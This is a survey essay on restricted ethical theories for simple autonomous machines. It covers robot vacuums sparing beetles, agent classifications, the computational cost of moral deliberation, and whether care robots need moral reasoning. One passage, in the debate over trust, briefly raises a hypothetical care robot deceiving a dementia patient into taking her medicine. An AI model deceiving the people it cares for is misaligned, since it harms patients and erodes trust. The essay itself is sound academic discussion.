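# Restricted ethical theories for simple autonomous machines

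## Simple autonomous machines and what moral theories assume about agents

A restricted ethical theory for a machine is a set of moral rules or values that covers only the situations and actions of one kind of machine. It belongs to machine ethics, a field in which philosophers and computer scientists study how to make computers and robots follow moral standards. The simplest cases involve household robots. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is crossing a carpet while its owner is at work, and a beetle is in its path. With nobody steering, the machine will either suck up the beetle or go round it. Most people would agree that killing an animal for no reason is at least slightly wrong. What would the vacuum cleaner need to act well?

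One answer is that a good machine does its job. Allen, Wallach and Smit wrote in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) that good chess computers win games and good robotic vacuum cleaners clean floors with little supervision. By that measure, a vacuum cleaner can treat the beetle as dirt. They argue that this sense of "good" is inadequate once machines work among people and away from their designers. An automaton that unknowingly hurts someone is no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but the person is still hurt. So they want machines to register possible harms and select their actions accordingly. However, they had complex, multipurpose machines in mind, so it is less clear how much of this requirement applies to a simple, single-purpose vacuum cleaner.

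A conscientious person in the same room would notice everything that matters morally about the situation (the beetle, the owner's wish for a clean floor, maybe a child who has been keeping the beetle as a pet), weigh these things against each other and act on the result. This is full moral deliberation. The roboticist Alan Winfield's robot does much less. It predicts the consequences of its possible next actions and follows hard-coded rules for minimising harm. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield reports that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper accepted that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, but said this is a much weaker claim than saying it can choose the right action all things considered.

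A simple autonomous agent is a machine that selects its own actions within a narrow task but cannot form or weigh moral reasons in general. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, robot mowers, and a basic care robot that brings an old man his pills. "Autonomous" is meant in the engineering sense that the machine runs for a while without supervision and makes some choices, which implies nothing about free will. Bendel uses a similar label in *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, and he later drew an annotated decision tree for a vacuum cleaner that spares insects.

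### Complete theories and restricted ones

Philosophers intend a complete moral theory to determine which actions are right, and why, for any agent in any situation. A restricted sub-theory covers only one kind of machine, the things that machine can do, and the situations it meets while doing them. Complete theories come in four main families.

Consequentialists judge an action by its outcomes. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, count only the well-being of everyone affected. For them, the beetle matters if it can feel anything, and they would weigh how much it feels against leaving the carpet slightly dirtier. Deontologists hold that people have duties, and that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about more good. A duty not to kill animals without reason would cover the beetle however little it feels.

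Contractualists call an act wrong when it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. Beetles cannot reject anything, so a contractualist has to either let somebody object on the beetle's behalf or leave it out. Virtue ethicists start from character and hold that the right thing to do is what a kind and sensible person would do. Such a person would probably pick the beetle up and put it outside.

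Nobody wrote these theories as programs. Allen and colleagues remark that philosophers have mostly studied moral agency without worrying whether anyone could apply their theories mechanically. Perhaps the theories need not run inside the machine. Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, an online exchange with readers, suggested that their main role may be to identify the dimensions on which people judge an action afterwards, such as overall well-being or respect for others. The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy had objected in the same exchange that people want a machine that picks the option that suits the situation, as a wise person would, whether or not it follows principles to do so. Dancy also thinks that no rules determine how a small difference between two situations changes what is appropriate. If he is right, a short list of rules can serve a vacuum cleaner only where its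 situations hardly vary, which is mostly true of carpets.

### Kinds of ethical agent

How much morality a machine needs depends partly on what sort of agent it is, and machine ethicists have two common ways of classifying agents. The philosopher James Moor distinguishes four classes in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its mechanism, usually for safety or security. Examples include a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground and a cash machine that checks the account before paying out.

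Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor says they act from ethics, whereas a cockpit alarm only acts according to it. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). Moor's prime example is a normal adult human.

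Moor recommends that the field aim for explicit agents and thinks implicit ones alone are too modest a goal. He had military drones and disaster relief in mind, and his advice looks doubtful for simpler machines. Peter Danielson brings up elevators in his review of Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Philosophers have argued for decades over the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Elevators are also driverless vehicles on tracks, but they never face this problem because the shaft keeps people out of the way, so they don't need to reason about ethics.

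Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line between implicit and explicit ethical agents. Winfield calls his harm-minimising robot explicit because it models consequences before choosing. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, would probably call it implicit. On their account, an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate it. An agent is explicit if some theory of ethical action predicts its behaviour better than any other known theory does, and nobody can guarantee that it will always comply. A machine that only maximises a number representing utility is still implicit.

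Dyrkolbotn and colleagues give the example of a robotic floor cleaner near a toddler at the top of some stairs. If the manufacturer could enumerate the environment and all the machine's computations, and show that it never pushes the child, the cleaner would be implicitly ethical. If it generally avoids pushing children because it predicts what would happen, but with no guarantee, it is explicitly ethical. A parent would surely prefer the guarantee, but they think nobody can give one in an open environment, and a home with a toddler is very open. They say a cleaner with neither the guarantee nor the reasoning should carry a clear label and run only under supervision.

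Wallach and Allen use two continuous dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity, instead of classes. Autonomy is what a technology has the power to do, according to a Yale Scientific profile of Wallach, and ethical sensitivity is which inputs it can use in deciding; a hammer has neither. Wallach and Allen use the term operational morality for machines low on both dimensions, where the moral significance of the machine's behaviour rests entirely with the people who design and use it. Functional morality begins higher up, with machines that can themselves assess some morally relevant features and respond to them. In *The Conscience Of The Machine*, Wallach places the boundary between the two at the point where designers can no longer predict how the system will behave with new inputs.

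Sorting four familiar agents by both schemes gives roughly this:

| Agent | Moor's kind | Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity | Type of morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Ethical-impact (it can keep a frail person warm) | Very low: switches a furnace or fan | None; it responds to temperature | Operational |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Ethical-impact; implicit if it stops for people | Moderate: picks its own route unsupervised | Very low: obstacles and edges | Operational |
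| Basic care robot | Implicit; explicit if it can weigh a refusal against a health risk | Moderate: acts around a vulnerable person | Low to middling: refusals, missed doses | Operational, with pressure towards functional |
| Adult human | Full | High | High | Full moral agency, beyond functional morality |

The thermostat serves as a contrast because it hardly selects actions. The care robot is the hardest to classify. Designers can foresee that a patient may refuse her medicine and can program a response, so the robot still counts as operational. But they may not foresee that she refuses because her daughter has already given her the dose.

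Writers also disagree about how to classify machines with hard-wired rules. *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) counts a system as functionally moral once such rules make it sensitive to ethically relevant features of its surroundings. By that definition, a vacuum cleaner with a beetle detector and an instruction to swerve would be functionally moral. On Wallach's account, the same machine is operationally moral, provided that its designers anticipated beetles. Either way, the designers chose the response and the machine only has to recognise when to use it.

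Wallach's crossing point depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine, so a simple machine can face a situation that calls for functional morality when it has only operational morality. This can happen to a vacuum cleaner when a hamster escapes onto the carpet, even though the machine's abilities haven't changed. The people behind the machine are then responsible for the result. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) holds developers and deployers responsible even for explicitly ethical systems, on the ground that these are not full moral agents.

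### Three assumptions about the agent

In 2016 a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, brought together moral philosophers and AI researchers. Its report, *Engineering Moral Agents* by Fisher, List and colleagues (2016), observed that humans have laws and informal norms to govern their dealings with one another but no similar structures for non-human agents. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* by Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), a paper that grew out of the seminar, argues that philosophers have built every moral theory so far on assumptions about who will follow it.

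One assumption is that the agent is human, so a theory written for people includes rules that a vacuum cleaner doesn't need and omits some that it does. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* notes that social codes commonly serve to offset emotions and self-centred drives, which a vacuum cleaner doesn't have. It also has no life to protect, so whatever a theory permits in self-defence does not apply to it. Danielson makes this point about military robots, which are expendable in a way soldiers are not. But the machine raises problems that a human cleaner doesn't, for instance when it records private information about the home and somebody hacks it.

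A subtler assumption, according to Charisi and colleagues, is that the agent can be a moral agent, meaning that it understands the concepts of right and wrong. The vacuum cleaner doesn't. They treat moral agency as a sliding scale and ask philosophers what happens to a given theory when an agent lower on the scale replaces the full moral agent, a question there was little reason to ask before. Moor would reply that rich understanding may be unnecessary. A chess program lacks consciousness but plays well because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it well. This is a decent answer to the claim that a robot must be conscious to behave ethically, but it is of little use for the vacuum cleaner, whose sensors don't supply adequate information.

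The remaining assumption concerns considered judgements, which are common-sense agreements about what is good or bad in particular cases. Charisi and colleagues give the example "Murder is bad except in exceptional circumstances". Philosophers assume that the agent can accept such judgements and act on them, and a moral dilemma is hard only because every option violates at least one of them. Machines can have difficulty even when there is no dilemma. Charisi and colleagues borrow a problem called Cake or Death, in which an agent is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. The answer is obvious to a moral philosopher, but a machine without the relevant background knowledge cannot settle it. Moor regards missing common sense as probably the most serious objection to robot ethics. The vacuum cleaner is even worse off, because it lacks the judgement that beetles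 differ from crumbs and quite possibly can't tell them apart.

This last failure seems the most serious of the three for a simple machine. A philosopher could rewrite a theory so that it no longer mentions human temptations or presupposes an understanding of wrongness, but rewriting the theory will not give the vacuum cleaner common sense. Somebody has to decide which judgements it needs and install them one by one.

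### Two proposals

Charisi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They write that the considered judgements a machine must have depend on the nature and abilities of its class of agents, so normative ethics should identify and develop a minimal theory instead of concentrating on a general account of right and wrong. They do not specify what the minimal theory would contain. Danielson had already suggested in his review that a morality for special-purpose robots may be more tractable than human ethics, which is general-purpose. He compares such robots to dogs, which people trust to follow some rules despite some temptations while the owner stays responsible.

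Their other proposal, which they say could run in parallel, is a normative theory exclusively for artificial agents. The famous example is Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws, which tell a robot not to harm humans or let them come to harm, to obey orders, and to protect itself, with earlier laws overriding later ones. Moor points out that the first law, taken seriously, might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm. The laws would not protect the beetle, since none of them mentions animals. Charisi and colleagues doubt that absolute prohibitions will work any better for machines than they have for people.

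Whichever route philosophers take, engineers must be able to implement the result. A program needs a response to every input its sensors can deliver. The paper overstates this requirement when it says that an algorithm must specify every scenario in which an ethical decision can arise. A vacuum cleaner's sensors can deliver far fewer inputs than there are things that can happen on a carpet, which is why a small theory looks feasible for such a machine. The theory could also go wrong for the same reason, because a beetle and a crumb may produce the same input.

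Does a simple autonomous agent need a complete moral theory, or is a restricted sub-theory enough? If a restricted one is enough, what justifies its rules, how should people write and test them, and where must the machine stop relying on them?

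## What full moral deliberation would cost a simple machine

A complete moral theory might require more computation than a simple machine can perform, which is one reason to give the machine a restricted theory. A robot vacuum cleaner has a small processor, a limited battery and perhaps a second before it reaches a beetle in its path. If full moral deliberation takes an hour, the machine will kill the beetle before it can decide whether to stop, whichever theory it uses.

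In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) used computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them, to assess how bad this problem is. He concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim for the best they can get with limited resources. By his account, Miles Brundage had reached a similar conclusion in 2014, in a less formal discussion of the limits of machine ethics.

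### Tractable, intractable and undecidable problems

Stenseke introduces the subject with the example of a salad bar, where a customer wants to make the best salad from 30 ingredients. If only the taste of each ingredient mattered, she could look at each one once and take the good ones. But good ingredients can be horrible together (his example is sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple), so she has to consider every combination to be sure of finding the best salad. There are 1,073,741,823 combinations, and considering one per second would take about 34 years.

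Picking ingredients one at a time is a tractable problem. For most computer scientists, this means that some algorithm solves it in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as n or n² for n ingredients. Finding the best combination is intractable. The number of salads doubles with every extra ingredient, so a computer that checked a billion salads a second would need 13 days for 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke's paper has 37 billion years, which looks like a slip.)

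A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve it in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every yes-or-no problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a quick general method for any NP-hard problem, and nearly all computer scientists expect that none exists, though nobody has proved it. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and they are probably harder still.

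Complexity theorists count steps instead of seconds because the number of steps hardly depends on the machine. A computer from the 1960s and a modern one both have to check the same billion salads.

### Predicting consequences

Stenseke begins with the easiest case for consequentialism, in which the machine can consult an oracle that instantly gives the moral value of any action's outcome. Choosing the best single action is then simple. With ten actions, the machine consults the oracle ten times and picks the action with the highest value. The problem stays tractable with several values, such as pleasure and fairness, if the machine can just add them up. Plans of up to two actions are also tractable.

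Longer plans are harder to evaluate because the value of a plan may differ from the sum of its parts and may depend on the order of the actions. For example, beeping before turning gives a child time to move, but beeping afterwards may not. With four actions, each used at most once, there are 15 possible plans if order doesn't matter and 64 if it does. With ten actions, there are 1,023 and 9,864,100.

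A real machine can also repeat its actions. Suppose a vacuum cleaner can go forward, turn left, turn right, stop or beep. The number of plans is then five multiplied by itself once for every step:

| Steps ahead | Number of plans | Time at a billion plans per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | About 3 millionths of a second |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | About a hundredth of a second |
| 20 | About 95 trillion | About 26 hours |
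| 30 | About 930 billion billion | About 30,000 years |

If each step lasts a second, 30 steps cover half a minute of vacuuming.

The machine has no oracle, so it has to predict outcomes itself. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something that may be the case and each arrow shows that the probability of one thing depends on another. One node might represent whether the dark spot is an animal, and another whether the brush will catch it. Computing exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them with a guaranteed accuracy. But the difficulty depends heavily on the network's shape, and the calculation is tractable in a simple chain, where each event depends only on the one before. Designers can therefore keep their networks simple, but Stenseke points out that the world may not be as simple.

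The machine also can't observe everything. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent acts step by step with only indirect evidence of the world's state, so it must track how probable each possible state is. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete if the agent plans for a limited number of steps and undecidable if it plans for an unlimited number, so a machine that had to count all the consequences of its actions, however distant, could not in general compute what to do.

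In another of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten has more children than babysitters, and the manager only learns what a child is doing while a babysitter is watching. Meanwhile the other children keep moving. Finding the allocation of babysitters that minimises mischief is PSPACE-hard, and even reliably approximating it is intractable. A care robot with several patients would have much the same problem. The problem gets harder when an agent has to predict other agents who are predicting it. With four models of other agents at each level and four levels of "she thinks that I think", the agent has to solve 256 partially observable problems, each of them PSPACE-complete.

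### Following rules

Rules look much less demanding. Programs already consist largely of instructions like "if X, do Y", and many machine ethicists, including Brundage, have held that deontology takes less computation than its rivals. Stenseke cites some evidence for this from Lindner and colleagues, who in 2020 studied how hard it is to check whether a plan of action is permissible. Checking a plan against simple deontological principles takes time proportional to the size of the problem, whereas the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete. But they also found that checking principles based on avoiding harm is almost certainly intractable, even though "avoid harm" sounds like a very simple rule.

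A machine with a stored response for every possible input wouldn't need to deliberate. It would look up the answer, which takes the same short time whatever the input. But the machine must recognise each input correctly, and the stored response must be appropriate every time that input occurs, so somebody has to have worked out all the right answers beforehand. Stenseke imagines a machine that only repeats a loop of intrinsically good actions, and concedes that this seems to work for toasters. He thinks that anything in a changing environment it can only partly observe would need godlike knowledge. A vacuum cleaner falls somewhere between a toaster and a machine of that kind.

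Rules become harder to apply as they become more general. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions, but a social robot in a classroom can cause harm in more ways than anyone could list. Stenseke also examines the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like others to treat them. An agent that consults only its own preferences can quickly check every action against each of them, though it is unclear how a machine such as a vacuum cleaner would like to be treated. If the agent consults everyone's preferences instead, with two actions, five preferences per person and 8 billion people, it must make 80 billion checks. This is still tractable, because the number of checks only grows in proportion to the number of people, but the agent would have to know what all of them prefer.

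It is harder to find the rules that would be best for everyone if everyone followed them. Game theorists treat this as a search for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Finding an equilibrium that also maximises total welfare is NP-hard.

Some engineers write rules in a formal logic so that a machine can derive its obligations from them. Broadly, the more a logic can express, the more computation it requires. Propositional logic only joins whole statements with words like "and" and "not", yet checking whether a set of such statements can all be true is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems with quickly checkable solutions. First-order logic adds "all" and "some", and no algorithm can decide in every case whether one of its formulas is valid. Logics for obligation, time and agency are mostly intractable and sometimes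 undecidable. However, Governatori and colleagues built a tractable logic of obligations and permissions in 2013. It can express only simple statements and their negations, with labels for what is obligatory or permitted, but a vacuum cleaner may not need much more.

It can also be hard to specify what the words in the rules mean. Words like "generous" and "selfish" describe behaviour and evaluate it at the same time. Philosophers call these thick concepts, and they disagree about whether anyone can separate the description from the evaluation. If nobody can, it's hard to see how an engineer could define cruelty in terms of sensor readings. Stenseke accepts, though, that "this toast is bad" could have a perfectly clear meaning for a toaster with a sensor for underdone, done and burnt toast. Stenseke also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible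 program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem doesn't rule out checking that one particular program behaves kindly, and an engineer only has to check the one she has written.

### Learning to be good

A full computational analysis of virtue ethics would require describing a whole human being, so Stenseke analyzes only one part, the ability to learn from experience. A machine that has learned a good response can produce it almost instantly, because most of the computation happens during training.

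The No Free Lunch theorem implies that there is no general answer to how many examples the machine would need. If every possible sequence of sunny and rainy days is equally probable, no method of predicting tomorrow's weather from past weather does better than tossing a coin. Learning works only when the designers build in some assumptions about the world, and those assumptions may be wrong.

With the right assumptions, the number can be quite small. Stenseke gives a formula from the theory of probably approximately correct learning:

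n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here n is the number of examples, |H| is the number of candidate rules the machine chooses between, ε is the acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding that rate. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is correct, and the designers accept a 5% error rate and a 1% chance of exceeding it. The machine then needs about 230 examples. With a million candidates, it needs only about 370.

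But the formula covers only the number of examples, not the computation needed to find a rule that fits them. Finding one is NP-hard even for some fairly simple kinds of rule. The formula also depends on the examples being labelled correctly and on new situations being like the old ones. A 5% error rate may also be far too high if the errors involve a toddler instead of a beetle.

Another problem with learning by trial and error is that the machine must make mistakes to learn. A care robot, for example, should not learn which doses are dangerous by giving them to patients.

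### Breadth, depth and regret

Complexity results apply to whole classes of problems, so they don't measure how much work a particular situation involves. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers a way to describe that work, starting with a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each node is someone or something that matters morally, and each edge means that one directly affects another. The carpet example might have three nodes (the beetle, the child who keeps it as a pet, and the owner) and two edges, because the beetle's death would upset the child and an upset child would affect the owner.

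An agent can simplify the graph by lumping several parties together, but then it has to treat all of them alike. Moral breadth is the number of nodes plus the number of edges in the graph that the agent actually uses. The carpet has a breadth of 3 + 2 = 5. Moral depth is the number of steps ahead that the agent evaluates. If b is breadth and H is depth, the cost of deliberating is:

cost = f(b) + Θ(H × b) × C

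The first term, f(b), represents the resources needed to represent the graph, which grow with breadth. Θ(H × b) is the work needed to follow one plan to its end, since the machine has to update every node and edge at every step. Θ means the work is proportional to H × b, to within a constant factor. C is the number of plans the machine has to compare.

Limited agents will sometimes choose a worse plan than an unlimited agent would. Moral regret, which doesn't require anyone to feel regret, is the value of the unlimited agent's plan minus the value of the limited agent's plan, counting all the consequences of both.

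Kanwal and colleagues model a small social network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction either the two extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once, but they also cause resentment, which spreads slowly. Over two steps, sanctioning all three scores better, at −0.088 against −0.297. Over ten steps, sanctioning only the extremists scores better, and over an unlimited future it scores −0.634 against −0.955. A moderator who plans only two steps ahead therefore has a moral regret of about 0.32, the difference between the last two scores.

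Too little breadth has the same effect. If the moderator lumps the connector together with the extremists, it can't sanction them separately and misses the better option however far ahead it looks. These numbers depend on parameters that Kanwal and colleagues chose, so they illustrate the mechanism but aren't evidence about real networks. But a vacuum cleaner that lumps beetles together with crumbs has a similar problem, because it can't spare the beetles while still picking up the crumbs.

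An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows how the cost grows. Suppose a machine has three actions (carry on, go round and stop) and compares every possible plan, so that C is 3 multiplied by itself H times. Ignore the cost of representing the graph, and count one unit for each node or edge at each step. On the carpet, with a breadth of 5 and a depth of 4, the cost is:

4 × 5 × 3⁴ = 1,620 units

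Now take a care robot in a nursing home, with 30 residents, nurses and relatives to consider and 50 links between them. It has a breadth of 80, and if it looks 12 steps ahead the cost is:

12 × 80 × 3¹² = 510,183,360 units

With exhaustive search, full moral deliberation takes about 315,000 times as much computation as deliberation that considers fewer people and looks less far ahead. Considering more people multiplies the computation by only 16, while looking further ahead multiplies it by nearly 20,000.

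A processor that handled a billion units a second would get through 510 million units in half a second. But looking 20 steps ahead in the same nursing home would take it about an hour and a half, and looking 30 steps ahead would take more than 15 years.

Exhaustive search is also the most wasteful method. Kanwal and colleagues don't assume it in their simplified model, where the resources needed rise in proportion to breadth and with a fixed power of depth. With that power and the model's constants all set to one, the carpet requires 25 units and the nursing home 1,040, including those needed to represent the graph. Even then, a machine with fixed resources has to give up roughly half its depth to double its breadth. But whether foresight is impractical or only somewhat demanding depends on how much of the search the machine can skip.

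Rules are one way for a machine to skip some of full moral deliberation. A rule that excluded one of the three actions at every step would reduce the number of plans in the nursing home from 531,441 to 4,096. Kanwal and colleagues interpret ethical theories in general as strategies for limited agents.

### Does the cost call for a smaller theory?

Most of Stenseke's results are about worst cases, so they don't establish that full deliberation is beyond a simple machine, or that the machine therefore needs a restricted sub-theory. If a problem is NP-hard, no known algorithm is quick on every input, but many may be quick on the inputs that a vacuum cleaner encounters. Stenseke himself says that intractability is no major concern when the input is sure to stay small. Many NP-hard problems also become manageable if just one feature of the input stays small. Conversely, an algorithm that takes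 n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable but is useless in practice. Learning systems are another reason for caution, since they often generalise well in practice and nobody has a rigorous explanation of why.

Oddly, the argument that full moral deliberation takes too long is weakest for the simplest machines. A vacuum cleaner has only a handful of actions, and few of their effects reach beyond the room, so it probably has time to deliberate fully. The nursing-home robot would run out of time.

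A defender of the argument could reply that the carpet problem is small only because it leaves out most morally relevant considerations. Full moral deliberation would cover them all, which might include the electricity the machine uses and what the child learns about animals from watching it. Designers who reduce the problem to three parties and four steps have already chosen a restricted set of considerations. This reply seems right, but it changes the argument. The restricted theory now depends on a judgement that the other considerations may be left out, which a complexity proof can't supply.

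Another option is to approximate. Perhaps a machine doesn't need to find the best possible action, as long as it does something permissible. Stenseke considers this objection and replies that someone still has to decide how far from the best is acceptable. An approximation might have a moral value of 50 where the best option has 100, and some problems are intractable even to approximate. This is a fair point about moral machines in general, but it has less force for the vacuum cleaner, because people can see that going round the beetle is good enough without knowing the best option. Also, a machine that approximates a complete theory is still using that theory.

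Allen's suggestion that the machine need not run the complete theory has a long history. Stenseke notes that the classic utilitarians, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, offered their principle as a standard for judging actions, not as a strict method of choosing them. Utilitarianism could therefore be true without a vacuum cleaner having to use it to choose its actions.

Switching to rules doesn't guarantee less computation either, as the results on harm avoidance and formal logic show. Rules take little computation when they are few and specific, and when the machine can easily detect the conditions that trigger them. "If an object moves by itself, stop" is such a rule, unlike "do no harm". Stenseke adds that even these simple rules have hidden drawbacks, because someone must first do the reasoning or collect the knowledge behind them, and a machine that just follows them never finds out whether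 another rule would have been better. Relying on rules may still be worthwhile for a mass-produced machine, since the designers can do the reasoning once for a million vacuum cleaners.

The results on how much computation full moral deliberation takes are a strong reason not to build a machine that deliberates exactly and about everything. They don't show whether a simple machine should instead follow a small set of rules or apply a complete theory roughly, looking only a short way ahead.

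### What faster chips would fix

A chip a thousand times faster would let the vacuum cleaner handle a problem a thousand times larger if the work grows in proportion to the problem's size. If the machine has to compare every plan, the same chip would let it look only about six steps further ahead when it has three actions to choose from at each step, and about four when it has five. Calling on a larger remote model would add computing power in the same way, but no amount of computing power can make an undecidable problem decidable.

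A simple machine can't deliberate fully, partly because its sensors are limited as well as its computing power. If a beetle and a crumb produce the same sensor reading, a faster chip won't help the machine tell them apart. If the camera does pick up a difference, a faster chip could help indirectly by running a better image-recognition program. Better sensors can also reduce the computation needed, because a machine that observes the state of the room directly doesn't have to track every state the room might be in.

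A machine with good sensors can still lack knowledge. It may identify the beetle correctly but have no record that the beetle is a pet. More computing power doesn't supply missing knowledge, as the golden rule illustrates. At a billion checks a second, comparing two actions against the preferences of 8 billion people would take 80 seconds, but no chip contains those preferences. Someone has to supply such information, or the machine has to gather it.

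Moral understanding is the hardest limit to assess. A program can contain the information that the brush will kill the beetle, and a number for how bad that is, without understanding why it is bad. Researchers disagree about whether computation could ever produce such understanding. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could convince Chinese speakers that it understood Chinese while only following rules for handling symbols. More speed wouldn't give the machine moral understanding if he is right, and even if he is wrong, the machine would presumably need a very different program, not just a faster one.

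Moral regret doesn't capture most of these failures. Kanwal and colleagues assume that the agent already has the correct moral values and knows how the world works, so in their model all regret comes from too little breadth or depth. A simple machine is more likely to go wrong before it starts deliberating. The vacuum cleaner sucks up the beetle because it has classified the beetle as dirt, and it would do the same with unlimited time to think.

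## Whether a machine that cannot deliberate needs a moral standard, and which

A reminder robot in a nursing home brings Mrs Novak her blood-pressure tablet every morning, and one morning she refuses it. The robot can accept her refusal, ask again later or call a nurse. Its record of her doses doesn't show why she refused. She may be confused, tired of the side effects or annoyed at being woken. The robot doesn't understand her health or her right to decide for herself, but whatever it does will favour one over the other.

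Some philosophers think that such a robot needs no moral theory, because engineers can make it safe and people can do the moral thinking. Others hold it to the same standard as a nurse and simplify only how it chooses. A few think that robots should meet a standard of their own. Torrance observes in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?* that the ethics of robotics looks very different depending on whether one sees the robot as a tool or as an embryonic person. The reminder robot is surely closer to a tool, which is one reason to keep moral theory out of it.

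### Is safe design enough?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) ask why anyone should build an artificial moral agent, a robot that reasons morally about more than safety and without real-time human input. They examine the reasons machine ethicists have offered and reject them all. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins point by point, but they don't defend moral reasoning for every machine. They accept that toasters need only be safe, and they think vacuuming floors doesn't require advanced moral capacities. So the two sides largely agree about the case of the beetle on the carpet but disagree about the case of Mrs Novak.

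Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a robot doesn't need moral reasoning just because it could hurt people, though preventing harm is the most obvious reason to provide it. Lawn mowers, blenders and automatic doors can hurt people too, but manufacturers put a guard on the mower and a sensor in the door, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. If every machine that could cause harm needed moral reasoning, and harm included leaked personal data, an internet-connected kettle would need it as well. They also object to the word "moral" because it encourages people to believe that the robot cares about them. They would call a robot that only avoids hurting people "safe" instead.

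Formosa and Ryan agree that robots should be safe, but describe three situations in which safety isn't enough. A robot may need to act to prevent harm, such as by pulling someone out of a river, which a robot designed only for safety wouldn't do. It may have to choose between people, like a robotic triage nurse with too little medicine for everyone. Or safety may conflict with something else that matters. In their example, a patient refuses medication, and a robot designed only for safety might try to make sure that she always takes it. Even in these situations, they want the robot to make the moral judgement only if leaving it to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

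That last condition matters a lot for Mrs Novak. A nurse is probably a few minutes away, and a blood-pressure tablet can usually wait, so by Formosa and Ryan's test the robot could leave the judgement to the nurse. But calling the nurse isn't neutral, since Mrs Novak may not want anyone to know that she has refused, and the robot still needs some instruction about when to call.

A second argument for moral machines is that they are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals and care homes, where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home is trained to be safe and reliable, but nobody demands that it reason about ethics. Similarly, an AI system called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and informs the operator, who makes the decision.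 Formosa and Ryan reply that an operator can stay in charge only when there is time. A self-driving car that has to brake or swerve can't wait for a person to decide. The reminder robot resembles Corti during the day, but perhaps not at night in a private flat.

Some also argue that complex robots need moral competence to govern themselves because nobody can predict what they will do in new situations. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict the situations a robot can face. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, couldn't predict its next move, but this worried nobody because it could only play Go. Robbins later developed this into the idea of "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes plates inside a closed box, which avoids the problems of a humanoid robot swinging plates around a kitchen. Formosa and Ryan object that a self-driving car can't be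 confined this way and still be useful. A vacuum cleaner is much easier to confine, and so is a robot that only delivers tablets. But a designer can't keep out Mrs Novak's reasons for refusing, which may come from anywhere in her life.

Ethicists disagree about whether moral reasoning would make people trust robots more. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find it inconsistent to call a machine unpredictable and also ask the public to trust it. They add that people rely on objects rather than trust them, because a broken appliance disappoints its owner but doesn't betray her. Formosa and Ryan think trust can come both from predicting what a robot will do and from understanding the principles it acts on. But they concede that moral reasoning may make a robot less predictable, and even less trustworthy if it deceives a dementia patient to get her to take her medicine. They conclude that trust doesn't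 settle whether robots should reason morally.

Machine ethicists have suggested that a moral robot could resist misuse by refusing to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that it is often unclear what counts as wrongdoing. An old woman might ask her robot for a fourth glass of wine, which may be bad for her health but is what she wants. Or a woman who has been drinking might try to drive away from a violent partner, but the breathalyser in her car stops the engine from starting. Formosa and Ryan say that a relative would usually fetch the wine, out of respect for the old woman's choice, and that a car without moral reasoning can't consider the second woman's situation.

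They could have taken this further. The breathalyser that traps her is the sort of safety feature that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend elsewhere. The car does no moral reasoning, but whoever designed the lock had already made a moral decision that drunk drivers should never start their engines.

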